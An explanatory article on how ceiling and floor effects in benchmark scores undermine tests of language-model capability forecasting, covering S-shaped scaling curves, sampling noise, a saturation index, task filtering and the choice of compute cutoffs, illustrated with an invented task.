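# Ceiling and floor effects in tests of benchmark forecasting

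## What a benchmark forecast is and why scores bunch at the top and bottom

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the share of questions it gets right, so a language model that answers 438 of 1,000 questions correctly scores 0.438, or 43.8%. A benchmark forecast is a prediction of a model's score made before anyone has tested the model, and often before anyone has trained it. Forecasters fit a curve to the rise in scores from weaker models to stronger ones, then extend it.

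Developers want such forecasts when they plan training runs. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the benchmark score a developer should expect from a given compute budget. Other people want to know early what coming models will be able to do, and *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) extrapolates scores on tests of software engineering, hacking and AI research for that purpose. Neither group has grounds for relying on a forecasting method that has only passed tests a fixed guess would also have passed, and developers may learn this only after paying for the training run.

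Because a score cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1, it is easy to build an empty test of this kind by accident. A ceiling effect occurs when scores bunch near the highest attainable value, and a floor effect occurs when they bunch near zero or the chance level (the score expected from random guessing). Both effects hide differences in ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. GPT and the much more capable GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while OpenAI's later reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles.

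Researchers call a benchmark saturated when its best models score near the attainable maximum and the differences between their scores are too small to distinguish from statistical noise. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated. They instead call a benchmark "stagnated" when its top models are indistinguishable but score well below the maximum, because better models may still get distinguishable scores on it.

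### Training compute and held-out models

To extend a trend from weak models to strong ones, a forecaster needs some measure of strength. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs, for floating-point operations) that went into training the model. Researchers often estimate it from two published numbers: the model's parameters, which are the adjustable values inside it, and its training tokens, the word fragments it learned from. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted about two operations per parameter for each token on the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction (one multiplication and one addition). The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

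training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama-2-7B, released in 2023, has 7 billion parameters, and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that it was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Its training compute is therefore about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs. A machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need a little over 970 days to do this much computation.

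The estimate is rough. Kaplan and colleagues left out a part of the compute that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. They also left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, which the later Chinchilla work counted. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. Errors of this size matter little to forecasters because they plot compute on a logarithmic axis, which lets them fit in models that differ enormously in compute. The models in one widely used collection range from 1.3 × 10²⁰ to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, a factor of nearly 50,000. Llama-2-7B is at 22.92 on that axis, the base-10 logarithm of 8.4 × 10²².

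The collection comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, which tests forecasts in a typical way. They gathered 77 openly available models and split them at a compute cutoff, by default the compute of Llama-2-7B. The forecasting curve was fitted to the 47 models at or below the cutoff, called the fitting models. It was then used to forecast the scores of the other 30, the held-out models, without using their known scores. Ruan and colleagues compared the forecasts with the actual scores, mainly by mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the two. If a method's forecasts are off by 0.1 for one model and 0.3 for another, its mean squared error is (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05.

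Compute is a poor measure of strength when models come from different developers. In the same collection, Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model that learned largely from synthetic text, scores 43.9% on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. Llama-2-7B scores 43.8% with about 70 times the compute. For this reason, Ruan and colleagues proposed the observational scaling law, a forecast that uses the scores of many existing models on standard benchmarks as its input and needs no new training runs. The score it predicts still has a floor and a ceiling.

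### Why the curve is S-shaped

Scores on a task usually form an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, divides the curve into three parts. A model whose ability is far below the benchmark's difficulty scores no better than random guessing. When ability and difficulty are about equal, the score grows roughly in proportion to ability. When ability is far above difficulty, the score stays at or near 100%.

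One way to explain the bend is to suppose that each question has its own difficulty and that a model answers those below its ability. If most questions are moderately difficult and a few are very easy or very hard, a steadily improving model's score rises slowly at first, quickly through the middle, and slowly again near the top. The curve is steeper when the questions are closer in difficulty, so Ho and colleagues use the slope of their fitted curves to measure how widely difficulty varies. The transition range is the range of compute or ability over which scores climb from near the floor to near the ceiling.

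The standard formula for such a curve is the logistic function. With x for the base-10 logarithm of compute,

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − m)))

where m is the point at which the score reaches one half and k sets the steepness. Nobody has derived this exact shape from first principles. Ho and colleagues chose it as the simplest smooth curve that is flat, then rising, then flat. It does describe data tolerably well. *Prescriptive Scaling* fits a curve of this family to the best scores that fine-tuned models reach at each level of compute, and reports an error of 2.2% on models outside the fitting data, against 3.6% for a baseline that ignores compute altogether. (The gap is real but smaller than one might expect, and a reader who saw only the 2.2% would have no way of knowing it.) *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-curve too, for compute spent on training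 by trial and reward, with the final plateau as a quantity to be estimated from the data.

The original scaling laws did not have this problem because Kaplan and colleagues forecast the loss, which measures how little probability a model gave to the word fragment that came next. They noted its "high ceiling and low floor", which let them follow trends over more than seven orders of magnitude, though they expected even the loss to flatten eventually. In contrast, all of the change in the share of correct answers on a single task may happen within one or two orders of magnitude.

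### Where the floor and the ceiling lie

The floor is at zero when the model has to produce the answer itself. Arithmetic tests usually require an exact match, so an answer counts only if every digit is correct. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) shows how this affects the score. If a model gets each digit right with probability q, it gets an L-digit answer right with probability of about q to the power L, ignoring any dependence between digits. For a five-digit answer, q = 0.5 gives a score of 3%, q = 0.9 gives 59% and q = 0.99 gives 95%. A model can therefore get much better at single digits while its score stays near zero. A small test adds to the problem, because the smallest score above zero on 100 questions is 1%.

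On multiple-choice questions the floor is at the chance level, 25% with four options and 50% with two. On tests that can't be passed by guessing, the floor is zero. A small model can be at or near both floors. In Ruan and colleagues' data, BLOOM-1.1B scores 26.7% on MMLU, which has four options per question, and 0% on HumanEval, which requires writing working programs. Scores can also stay near the floor over a wide range of compute. The Pythia models in the same data were all trained on the same amount of text, and compute grows about 166-fold from the smallest to the largest, but the MMLU score only goes from 25.3% to 25.6%. Over the same range, the score on HellaSwag, a four-option test of choosing how a short passage continues, goes from 27% to 70%. The models differed greatly in ability, but MMLU was too hard for them to show the difference.

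A benchmark's ceiling is 100% only if its answer key is right. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked samples of fifteen popular benchmarks and found faults in about 5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One problem introduces ten stalls of cows and then divides new cows among "the twenty stalls". Scores on older benchmarks often level off at around 90–95%. On most of the fifteen, faulty questions caused more than half of the remaining failures. The rest were real mistakes by the models, obscured by the faulty questions, so a plateau at 95% does not prove that the models have mastered the task.

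Errors in the answer key can make the ceiling much lower than that. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, but in the virology section they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. Ten leading models all scored between 55% and 60% on virology, but between 86% and 93% on the questions without errors. Anyone who saw only the first set of scores might have placed these models in the middle of the S-curve, with plenty of room to improve.

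It would be wrong, though, to set the ceiling at 100% minus the share of faulty questions. By that rule no model should have passed 43% in virology. Models sometimes agree with a faulty key, either because the question has two defensible answers or, as Gema and colleagues suspect for some subjects, because the question and its wrong answer were in the training data. The height of a lowered ceiling is something to estimate. To allow for a floor c and a ceiling d, a forecaster can stretch the logistic curve between them:

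score = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−k(x − m)))

If chance level is 0.25 and the ceiling is 0.95, the midpoint of the transition range is a score of 0.60 instead of 0.50.

### An invented task

A made-up example with known answers makes it easier to see what a forecaster can and cannot learn from each part of the curve. The task below is invented, and no real model has these scores. Its floor is 0 and its ceiling 1, and its curve is

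score = 1 / (1 + exp(−4(x − 22)))

with eight models spaced half an order of magnitude apart, from x = 20.5 to x = 24. Each has about 3.2 times the compute of the one before.

| x (log₁₀ of compute) | Training compute (FLOPs) | True score | Log-odds | Standard error of the log-odds, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5 | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.002 | −6 | 2.0 |
| 21.0 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 0.018 | −4 | 0.75 |
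| 21.5 | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 0.119 | −2 | 0.31 |
| 22.0 | 1.0 × 10²² | 0.500 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 22.5 | 3.2 × 10²² | 0.881 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 23.0 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 0.982 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 23.5 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.998 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 24.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.9997 | 8 | 5.5 |

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. They stretch the scale near 0 and 1 and turn a logistic curve into a straight line. Here the log-odds are 4(x − 22), so they rise by 2 from each model to the next. A straight line is easy to extend, which makes this scale convenient for forecasting, and Ruan and colleagues essentially fit their curves on it. If the true scores were known exactly, the scores of any two models in the table would determine the line and therefore every other score, however close those two models were to the floor or ceiling.

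### Why the ends carry little information

Scores are never known exactly, because a benchmark has a limited number of questions. The standard error of a score, its typical distance from the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions, is about √(p(1 − p)/n) for n questions. (Akhtar and colleagues use the same formula but replace n with a smaller effective number, by default its square root, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate their comparison.) To carry this error over to the log-odds, multiply it by the slope of the log-odds at p, which is 1/(p(1 − p)). The result is

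standard error of the log-odds ≈ 1 / √(n p(1 − p))

With 100 questions, this error is 0.20 at a score of 0.5, 0.75 at 0.982 and 2.0 at 0.9975, the unrounded score of the model at x = 23.5. The bottom of the curve is symmetrical, with errors of 0.75 at 0.018 and 2.0 at 0.0025. Neighbouring models in the invented task are 2 apart, so the error is a tenth of that gap in the middle of the curve and as large as the gap at 0.9975. In terms of compute, a score in the middle of the known curve places a model to within about 12%, while a score of 0.9975 places it only to within a factor of about three. The benchmark would need roughly 10,000 questions to bring the error at 0.9975 down to 0.20.

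Scores near the ends of the scale have smaller standard errors, but the differences between models shrink even faster. On 100 questions, the standard error is 5 percentage points at a score of 0.5 and half a point at 0.9975. Moving from x = 22 to x = 22.5 raises the score by 38 points, more than seven times the standard error at the start of the step. Moving from 23.5 to 24 raises it by 0.2 points, less than half the standard error at the start of that step.

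Even the formula stops working very close to the end of the scale. A model with a true score of 0.9975 makes on average a quarter of a mistake per 100 questions, so about 78% of the time it makes none. Its measured score is then 100% and its measured log-odds are infinite, so the value of 5.5 in the last row of the table only indicates that 100 questions provide almost no information there. Ho and colleagues had the same problem with scores near the floor in real data. On the newest benchmarks in their collection, few models did well, most scores lay on the flat part of the curve, and they thought their method had probably overestimated how hard those benchmarks are.

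In a test of a forecasting method, it matters which models land on the flat parts of the curve. Suppose the cutoff in the invented task is x = 21. The two fitting models get about two questions right between them out of 200, and no method could fit a dependable line to those scores, even though the held-out models cover nearly the whole range. Now suppose the cutoff is the compute of Llama-2-7B, x = 22.92. The fitting models cover the curve up to 0.881, but the three held-out models score 0.982, 0.998 and 0.9997, so a constant forecast, which predicts the same number for every held-out model, does very well if that number is 100%. A forecasting test is a trivial prediction task if a constant forecast does about as well on it as any method. Ruan and colleagues ran into one with real arithmetic problems at this same cutoff. Too many of the fitting models were already close to perfect, so the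 researchers lowered the cutoff for those problems to a quarter of that value.

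## Checking a benchmark for ceiling and floor effects before using it

A forecaster can find most ceiling and floor effects before fitting any curve. The checks need only the scores of existing models, the compute that went into them and the number of questions in the benchmark. Anyone judging a published forecasting test can run the same checks if the study lists its scores.

### Plot the scores against compute

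The first step is to plot every available score against the logarithm of training compute, with a separate line connecting the models in each family (a series from one developer that differ mainly in size). Without these lines, differences between developers can hide where the curve bends.

The main thing to look for is a flat stretch at either end of the score curve. Ruan and colleagues found these on several common benchmarks. HellaSwag and WinoGrande saturated quickly for large models, and weak models did no better than random guessing on MMLU and GSM8K.

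The plot may also show a curve that is not S-shaped. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, the smallest Pythia model scores 47.5% and the largest 33.0%, but the much larger Qwen-72B scores 60.2%. A logistic curve fitted only to the Pythia models would slope downwards, and adjusting its floor or ceiling would not correct this.

### Count the models in the transition range

A useful test needs fitting models that show a trend and held-out models whose scores are still changing. To count them, the forecaster has to decide how far from the floor and ceiling a score must be. There is no agreed figure, but excluding scores in the top and bottom tenths of the range between them is a reasonable start. On the invented task, this keeps scores between 0.1 and 0.9, so only three of the eight models count. All three are held out if the cutoff is x = 21 and used for fitting if it is x = 22.92, so either split leaves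 one group with no models in the transition range.

For MMLU, with a floor of 25% and a nominal ceiling of 100%, the same rule keeps scores between 32.5% and 92.5%. At Ruan and colleagues' default cutoff, about ten of the 47 fitting models and all but a few of the 30 held-out models score in this range. A test on MMLU would therefore have plenty of held-out scores to predict, but the forecast would depend on about ten models, three of them from the Qwen1.5 family.

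A single model used in the fit can make a large difference to a forecast's accuracy. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) trained 104 models for *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* and used small ones to forecast the error rates of larger ones. Their forecast of the average error rate on 17 tasks for a model with 6.9 billion parameters was off by 0.05% of the true value. When they left the largest model used in the fit out of the step that links loss to error rate, the forecast was off by 10.64%. That model had used about nine-tenths of the compute behind the fit.

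### Compare the spread of scores with sampling noise

Scores can lie in the transition range and still be too close together to tell the models apart. For two models with scores p₁ and p₂ on n questions,

standard error of the difference ≈ √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The forecaster should compare the highest and lowest scores among the held-out models, and then among the fitting models. By convention, a gap smaller than 1.96 standard errors could easily be noise. On the invented task with 100 questions and the cutoff at x = 22.92, the held-out models' scores run from 0.982 to 0.9997, a gap of 1.3 standard errors. With the cutoff at x = 21, the gap between the two fitting models is 1.1 standard errors.

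A gap larger than the noise does not guarantee a trend. Among the Pythia models, the one with 1 billion parameters has the lowest MMLU score, 24.3%, and the one with 2.8 billion has the highest, 26.8%. MMLU has roughly 14,000 test questions, so sampling noise would typically spread eight guessing models over about one point. The Pythia scores differ by more than that, but in no order of size. (Models that guess may favour a particular answer letter, for instance, which changes the score slightly without any knowledge of the subject.)

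The spread of scores also matters, even when noise is negligible. Of Ruan and colleagues' 30 held-out models, the 22 that do not specialise in program code all score between about 76% and 89% on HellaSwag, which is inside the transition range by the rule above. The best model in the fitting set scores 81%. A constant forecast of 81% would be wrong by no more than eight points for any of the 22 models, so a method would have to be quite accurate to show any advantage over it.

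### Find the real floor and ceiling

All of these checks depend on knowing where the floor and ceiling are. The forecaster should check the chance level against the scores of the weakest models. When a benchmark combines tasks with different chance levels, the forecaster should correct each task's accuracy for chance before averaging. Ruan and colleagues did this for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

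The ceiling is harder to find than the floor, because faulty answer keys can lower it and the best score so far may only reflect the limits of current models. If the leading models have stopped improving at 60%, someone has to read the questions they still fail before treating 60% as the ceiling.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues reduced the comparison of spread with noise to a single number, the saturation index. It uses the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark, s₁ and s₅. They chose the top five because most benchmarks in their collection had scores for only about five to seven recent, highly capable models. The calculation begins by replacing the number of questions n with an effective number,

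n_eff = n^α

where α is 0.5 by default, so that 10,000 questions count as 100. The next step is to divide the gap between the two scores by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff)

The index is then

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index equals 1 when the top five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call an index below 0.01 very low, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or more very high.

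These labels do not match the usual significance test. A gap of 1.96 standard errors gives an index of about 0.02, while an index of 0.7 requires a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors. Even on a benchmark with a "low" or "moderate" index, the gap between the leading models may therefore be too small to tell them apart reliably.

Suppose the best model on a benchmark of 1,000 questions scores 0.99 and the fifth-best scores 0.97. The result depends heavily on α:

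| α | Effective number of questions | Standard error of the gap | R | Saturation index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.197 | 0.10 | 0.99 | very high |
| 0.5 (default) | 31.6 | 0.035 | 0.57 | 0.72 | high |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.006 | 3.20 | 0.00004 | very low |

One model made 10 mistakes and the other made 30. With α = 1, the formula gives the ordinary sampling error. The gap between the models is more than three times that error, so the benchmark separates them, even though the same scores count as high saturation at the default setting.

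The default keeps the largest benchmarks, which have several hundred thousand questions, from dominating the ranking. But a forecaster who wants to know whether a particular benchmark can separate its models should use α = 1. The result will be somewhat optimistic when the scores come from different leaderboards, because differences in how people run the test add error that the formula leaves out.

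The choice of α matters as much in the real data. When Akhtar and colleagues changed it from 0.5 to 1, only 18.3% of the benchmarks (11 of 60) kept their label. When they changed it to 0, 23.3% did, and when they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% did. Most benchmarks that changed label moved to a neighbouring one. The ranking is much more dependable than the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between α = 0.5 and α = 1.

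### What the index showed on 60 benchmarks

At the default settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had a high or very high index, and 14 of those were very high. Raising α can only lower an index or leave it unchanged, so with the ordinary sampling error the count would be at most 29, and probably smaller.

Benchmarks with more questions tended to have a lower index, even in a regression that also included age, answer format and other properties. Part of this relationship comes from the formula. If the benchmark in the example had 10,000 questions instead of 1,000, its index at the default setting would fall from 0.72 to 0.36 without any change in the scores. More questions make it easier to separate models, but the correlation is weak evidence for this because the effect is built into the formula.

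The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 42.9% of those released in the previous two years to 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts had lower indices than others of similar age. There was no meaningful difference between multiple-choice benchmarks and those with open-ended answers.

It is still unclear whether a benchmark lasts longer if its questions stay secret, as many people expect. Akhtar and colleagues report in their study's conference abstract that hiding the test data "shows no protective effect", but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. That sample was too small to detect anything but an enormous effect. Even if none of the four had been saturated, a random draw of four from the 60 would give that result about 6% of the time.

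### Saturation and stagnation

A saturated benchmark differs from a stagnated one only in how close its top scores are to the ceiling, but the index measures only how similar those scores are. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far instead of an independent estimate of the ceiling, so five closely bunched top scores always count as near the "ceiling". Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore be stagnated rather than saturated, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the two are often hard to tell apart.

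The index can even be higher for a benchmark with plenty of room for improvement than for one near its ceiling. If the best model scores 0.52 and the fifth-best 0.50 on 1,000 questions, the default index is 0.975, compared with 0.72 for scores of 0.99 and 0.97. The gap is the same, but sampling error is largest in the middle of the scale. A forecaster who rejected every benchmark with a very high index would exclude the first benchmark, even though scores could still rise by nearly half the scale.

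Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, computed the index for different types of task. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one had high saturation. Scores on two question-answering benchmarks with more ambiguous questions, Natural Questions and QuAC, also levelled off well below the maximum.

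Majumdar explains such plateaus differently from Akhtar and colleagues. Majumdar holds that each task has a "reliability ceiling", the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. An arithmetic problem determines its answer, but a request for a story leaves much to the reader's taste, so its ceiling is lower and more compute cannot raise it. Akhtar and colleagues allow that a new kind of model, such as one that reasons at length or uses tools, could start to separate the scores again. A single set of top scores is compatible with both explanations. Majumdar's ceiling is also a ratio of information quantities, so forecasters can't read from it the percentage at which a benchmark's scores will level off. If later models score above a plateau, a forecast that treated it as the ceiling will be too low.

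### Why a low index does not clear a benchmark for forecasting

A low index means only that the best model is well ahead of the fifth-best. A forecasting test also needs differences among the held-out models and a visible trend among the fitting models, most of which usually score far below the top five.

A low index can be misleading, as in the invented task. Its top five scores run from 0.50 to 0.9997, so with 100 questions the default index is about 0.00005, which means very low saturation. Yet the task is a poor test at either cutoff, x = 21 or x = 22.92. The index is the same at both because the formula does not include the cutoff.

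### Which tasks studies leave out

Researchers often deal with floor and ceiling effects by dropping the affected tasks. This is sensible, but the result then depends partly on the rule for choosing which tasks to drop.

In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) used results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by many researchers. After excluding tasks on which every model scored zero, tasks with fewer than 100 examples, and some others, they had 56,143 results from 51 models. Their best methods explained more than 95% of the variation in scores when they held out results at random, but 86% when they held out whole model families on whole tasks.

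Ruan and colleagues selected three benchmarks from a newer, harder public leaderboard: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard. They dropped IFEval, a test of following instructions, and MUSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, because too few open models had non-trivial scores. They also dropped MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, because it was too easy to predict from the benchmarks they used as inputs, which can happen even when scores are far from the ceiling.

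Gadre and colleagues kept 17 of 46 tasks. They included a task only if at least one model with 0.154 billion parameters scored at least 10 percentage points above chance on it. These models were trained on up to 99 billion tokens.

### How a filter changes the result

Dropping tasks can make a forecasting method look much more accurate than it is. Suppose a study has ten tasks. On four of them, the fitting models already show a trend, and the method's mean squared error is 0.002. On the other six, the fitting models are all at the floor while the held-out models climb, and the error is 0.05. A study that drops the six reports an error of 0.002, but the average over all ten is 0.031, about fifteen times as large. A developer who relied on the smaller number for a new task on which every current model fails would badly underestimate the error.

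The bias can go the other way if the held-out models also stay at the floor. If the error on those six tasks were 0.0001, the average over all ten would be about 0.0009, less than half the average for the four tasks alone. Ye and colleagues made their test harder by leaving out tasks on which every model scored zero, because those scores are easy to predict. Excluding tasks with few examples probably made it easier, because it removed noisy scores. Ruan and colleagues also left out an easy prediction when they dropped MMLU-Pro.

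Gadre and colleagues say that adding tasks with near-chance scores, such as MMLU, does not invalidate their results. This is plausible, but their results are limited evidence about tasks that models learn late, because they leave the study of models with non-trivial MMLU scores to future work. Their results for individual tasks fit their claim, since the filter that selected their 17 tasks excluded at least one task that was easier to forecast than one it kept. Depending on the training data, their forecasts of the error rate were off by 2% to 17% of the true value for OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that was excluded, and by 26% to 82% for HellaSwag, which was kept. Their forecast of the average was very accurate despite large errors on single tasks.

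Someone forecasting the next generation of models cannot filter benchmarks with a rule that depends on that generation's scores. Gadre and colleagues' rule uses only small models' scores, so a forecaster could apply it before anyone trains the large model. Ye and colleagues' rule about zero scores uses every model in the collection, including those whose results they later predict. Ruan and colleagues refer to "existing" open models without limiting these to the models used for fitting.

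Readers can allow for a filter if the study states how many tasks it started with, the exact threshold, and which models' scores were compared with that threshold. Gadre and colleagues report all three. Ruan and colleagues name the benchmarks they dropped but give no threshold for a "non-trivial" score. A study should also list the method's error on each dropped task, together with the fitting and held-out scores, so that readers can recalculate the average under a different rule. Researchers should fix the rule before they look at the held-out scores. With 46 candidate tasks, many thresholds are defensible, and a researcher who tries several can usually find one that favours the method.

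## Choosing the compute cutoff and other ways to hold models out

Raising the compute cutoff adds models to the set used to fit the forecast and leaves fewer, stronger models to test it on. Moving the cutoff too far in either direction can ruin the test. Tasks that models learn early need a lower cutoff than tasks they learn late.

### What each cutoff leaves on the invented task

The table shows how four possible cutoffs divide the eight models of the invented task. Its last column gives the range that should contain 95% of forecasts for the first held-out model, if each model answers 100 questions and the forecaster fits a logistic curve with a known floor of 0 and ceiling of 1.

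| Cutoff (FLOPs) | Fitting scores | Held-out scores | Range of forecasts for the first held-out model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0.002, 0.018, 0.119, 0.500, 0.881, 0.982 | 0.998, 0.9997 | 0.993 to 0.999 |
| 10²² | 0.002, 0.018, 0.119, 0.500 | 0.881, 0.982, 0.998, 0.9997 | 0.77 to 0.94 |
| 3.2 × 10²¹ | 0.002, 0.018, 0.119 | 0.500, 0.881, 0.982, 0.998, 0.9997 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| 10²¹ | 0.002, 0.018 | 0.119, 0.500, 0.881, 0.982, 0.998, 0.9997 | 0.001 to 0.95 |

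(The ranges come from the standard large-sample formula for a fitted logistic curve. It is only a rough guide in the last row.)

With the cutoff at 10²³, the forecast is very accurate because both held-out scores are above 0.99, where the S-curve is so flat that errors in log-odds hardly change the predicted score. The extra fitting models do not explain the accuracy, since the standard error of the forecast for the first held-out model is larger at this cutoff (0.51 in log-odds) than at 10²² (0.41).

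With a cutoff of 10²², the fitting scores stop halfway up the curve. These four scores determine the curve well enough for a useful forecast, and the first held-out score is far enough from 1 to expose a bad forecast. But the other three held-out models score above 0.98, so most of the test depends on a single model. A crude method could also pass, since a straight line through the last two fitting scores, capped at 1, would forecast 0.881 for the first held-out model and 1 for the rest, which is almost exactly right.

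The same crude method fails at a cutoff of 3.2 × 10²¹, where it forecasts 0.22 for a model that scores 0.50. This cutoff would be the best of the four if the benchmark were larger. With 100 questions per model, even the correct type of curve gives forecasts from 0.17 to 0.83, but with 1,000 questions the forecasts range only from 0.38 to 0.62. The best cutoff therefore depends on the number of questions as well as the shape of the curve.

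With a cutoff of 10²², a forecaster who does not already know the ceiling also cannot determine it from the fitting models. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 0.7, a midpoint of 21.8 and a steepness of 5 gives 0.001, 0.013, 0.128 and 0.512 on the four fitting models. A 100-question test could not distinguish these scores from the true ones. Ruan and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the ceiling at 100% and letting only the floor vary, which works if the answer key is sound.

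### Why a low cutoff can make the test impossible

The last row of the table looks like a very demanding test, because six of the eight models are still to be predicted. However, the two fitting scores do not contain enough information to predict them. Compare the true curve, which has its midpoint at x = 22 and a steepness of 4, with a curve that has its midpoint at 23 and a steepness of 2:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | True curve | Alternative curve |
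|---|---|---|
| 3.2 × 10²⁰ (fitting) | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 10²¹ (fitting) | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 3.2 × 10²¹ | 0.119 | 0.047 |
| 10²² | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 3.2 × 10²² | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 10²³ | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The curves meet at 10²¹, so only the smallest model's score could distinguish them. On 100 questions, that model gets nothing right 78% of the time under the true curve and 51% of the time under the alternative, so zero is the most likely score under both. Distinguishing the two curves reliably would take roughly 1,500 questions. At 10²², the true curve forecasts 0.50 and the alternative forecasts 0.12. A steeper curve, with its midpoint at 21.5 and a steepness of 8, also passes through 0.018 at 10²¹, but it forecasts 0.98 at 10²².

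A hard test rewards a method for making better use of the data. This cutoff leaves almost no data to use, so the method that happened to assume the right steepness wins. That assumption may be reasonable, for example if the forecaster took the steepness from similar tasks, but the test then mainly checks whether the assumption was right. Checking that would take many such tasks, because one success could easily be luck.

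Scores near the floor can also weaken forecasts made from other benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling law uses three principal components, which are weighted combinations of a model's scores on standard benchmarks. These components usually measure a model's strength better than compute does, but the forecaster still has to use the fitting scores to estimate how they relate to the new task. That requires estimating three weights and a constant, compared with two parameters for a logistic curve on compute, and scores near the floor provide little information about any of them.

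A forecaster can check whether a cutoff is too low by fitting a curve, then repeatedly drawing new random scores from it for the fitting models and refitting. If the resulting forecasts for the held-out models spread over most of the scale, the fitting scores are not enough to test that method. The first curve may be badly wrong, so the forecaster should repeat the check with other curves that fit about as well.

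### Trying many cutoffs

Ruan and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the cutoff by repeating the test at many cutoffs, chosen so that the share of held-out models fell in equal steps from 60% to 5%. In the full collection of 77 models, that is a drop from about 46 held-out models to about four. They plotted the mean squared error against the held-out share and summarised the results with the area under the curve, which is roughly proportional to the average error because the steps are equal.

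Earlier researchers had called four of the tasks in the sweep "emergent" because the ability seemed to appear suddenly in large models. For these tasks, Ruan and colleagues ran a second sweep that held out the models with the highest scores on the task instead of those with the most compute. The table gives the areas, multiplied by 1,000, for forecasts from training compute alone and from three components, and lower values are better.

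| Task | Split by compute: forecast from compute | Split by compute: forecast from components | Split by score: forecast from compute | Split by score: forecast from components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 17.0 | 5.6 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
| Persian question answering | 19.1 | 41.6 | 10.7 | 6.3 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 20.5 | 9.0 | 75.3 | 21.7 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 21.6 | 6.7 | 44.8 | 13.1 |

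Ruan and colleagues report lower areas for the components than for compute in seven of the eight comparisons. In six of those, the area for compute is between 1.7 and 3.5 times as large. In the seventh, word unscrambling split by score, the two areas are nearly equal. The components also had lower areas in all three sweeps on GSM8K, where Ruan and colleagues varied how they prompted the models. In those sweeps, the area for compute was about 5 to 34 times as large.

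The one loss, on Persian question answering, shows why a sweep of cutoffs is worth doing. At the default cutoff, the components had a mean squared error of 0.0015, about a sixth of the 0.0095 for compute, but over the whole sweep they did more than twice as badly as compute. A forecast from only one component had an area of 6.3 on the same sweep. Three components probably gave the method too much freedom at cutoffs where the models used for fitting scored barely above the floor.

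### What a sweep leaves unsolved

A sweep of cutoffs protects against a lucky or convenient choice of one cutoff. It does not show why the error changes, because each change in the cutoff can alter both the fitting models and the test models. When the cutoff on the invented task rises from 10²² to 10²³, the fitting set gains two models and the test set loses its only model in the transition range. The error falls, but we can't tell how much the extra fitting data helped.

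Researchers can separate the two effects by changing the fitting models while keeping the held-out models the same. Suppose they always forecast the invented model at 3.2 × 10²², with 100 questions per model. The standard error of the forecast, in log-odds, falls from 6.7 when fitting stops at 10²¹ to 1.5 at 3.2 × 10²¹ and 0.4 at 10²², entirely because of the change in fitting data.

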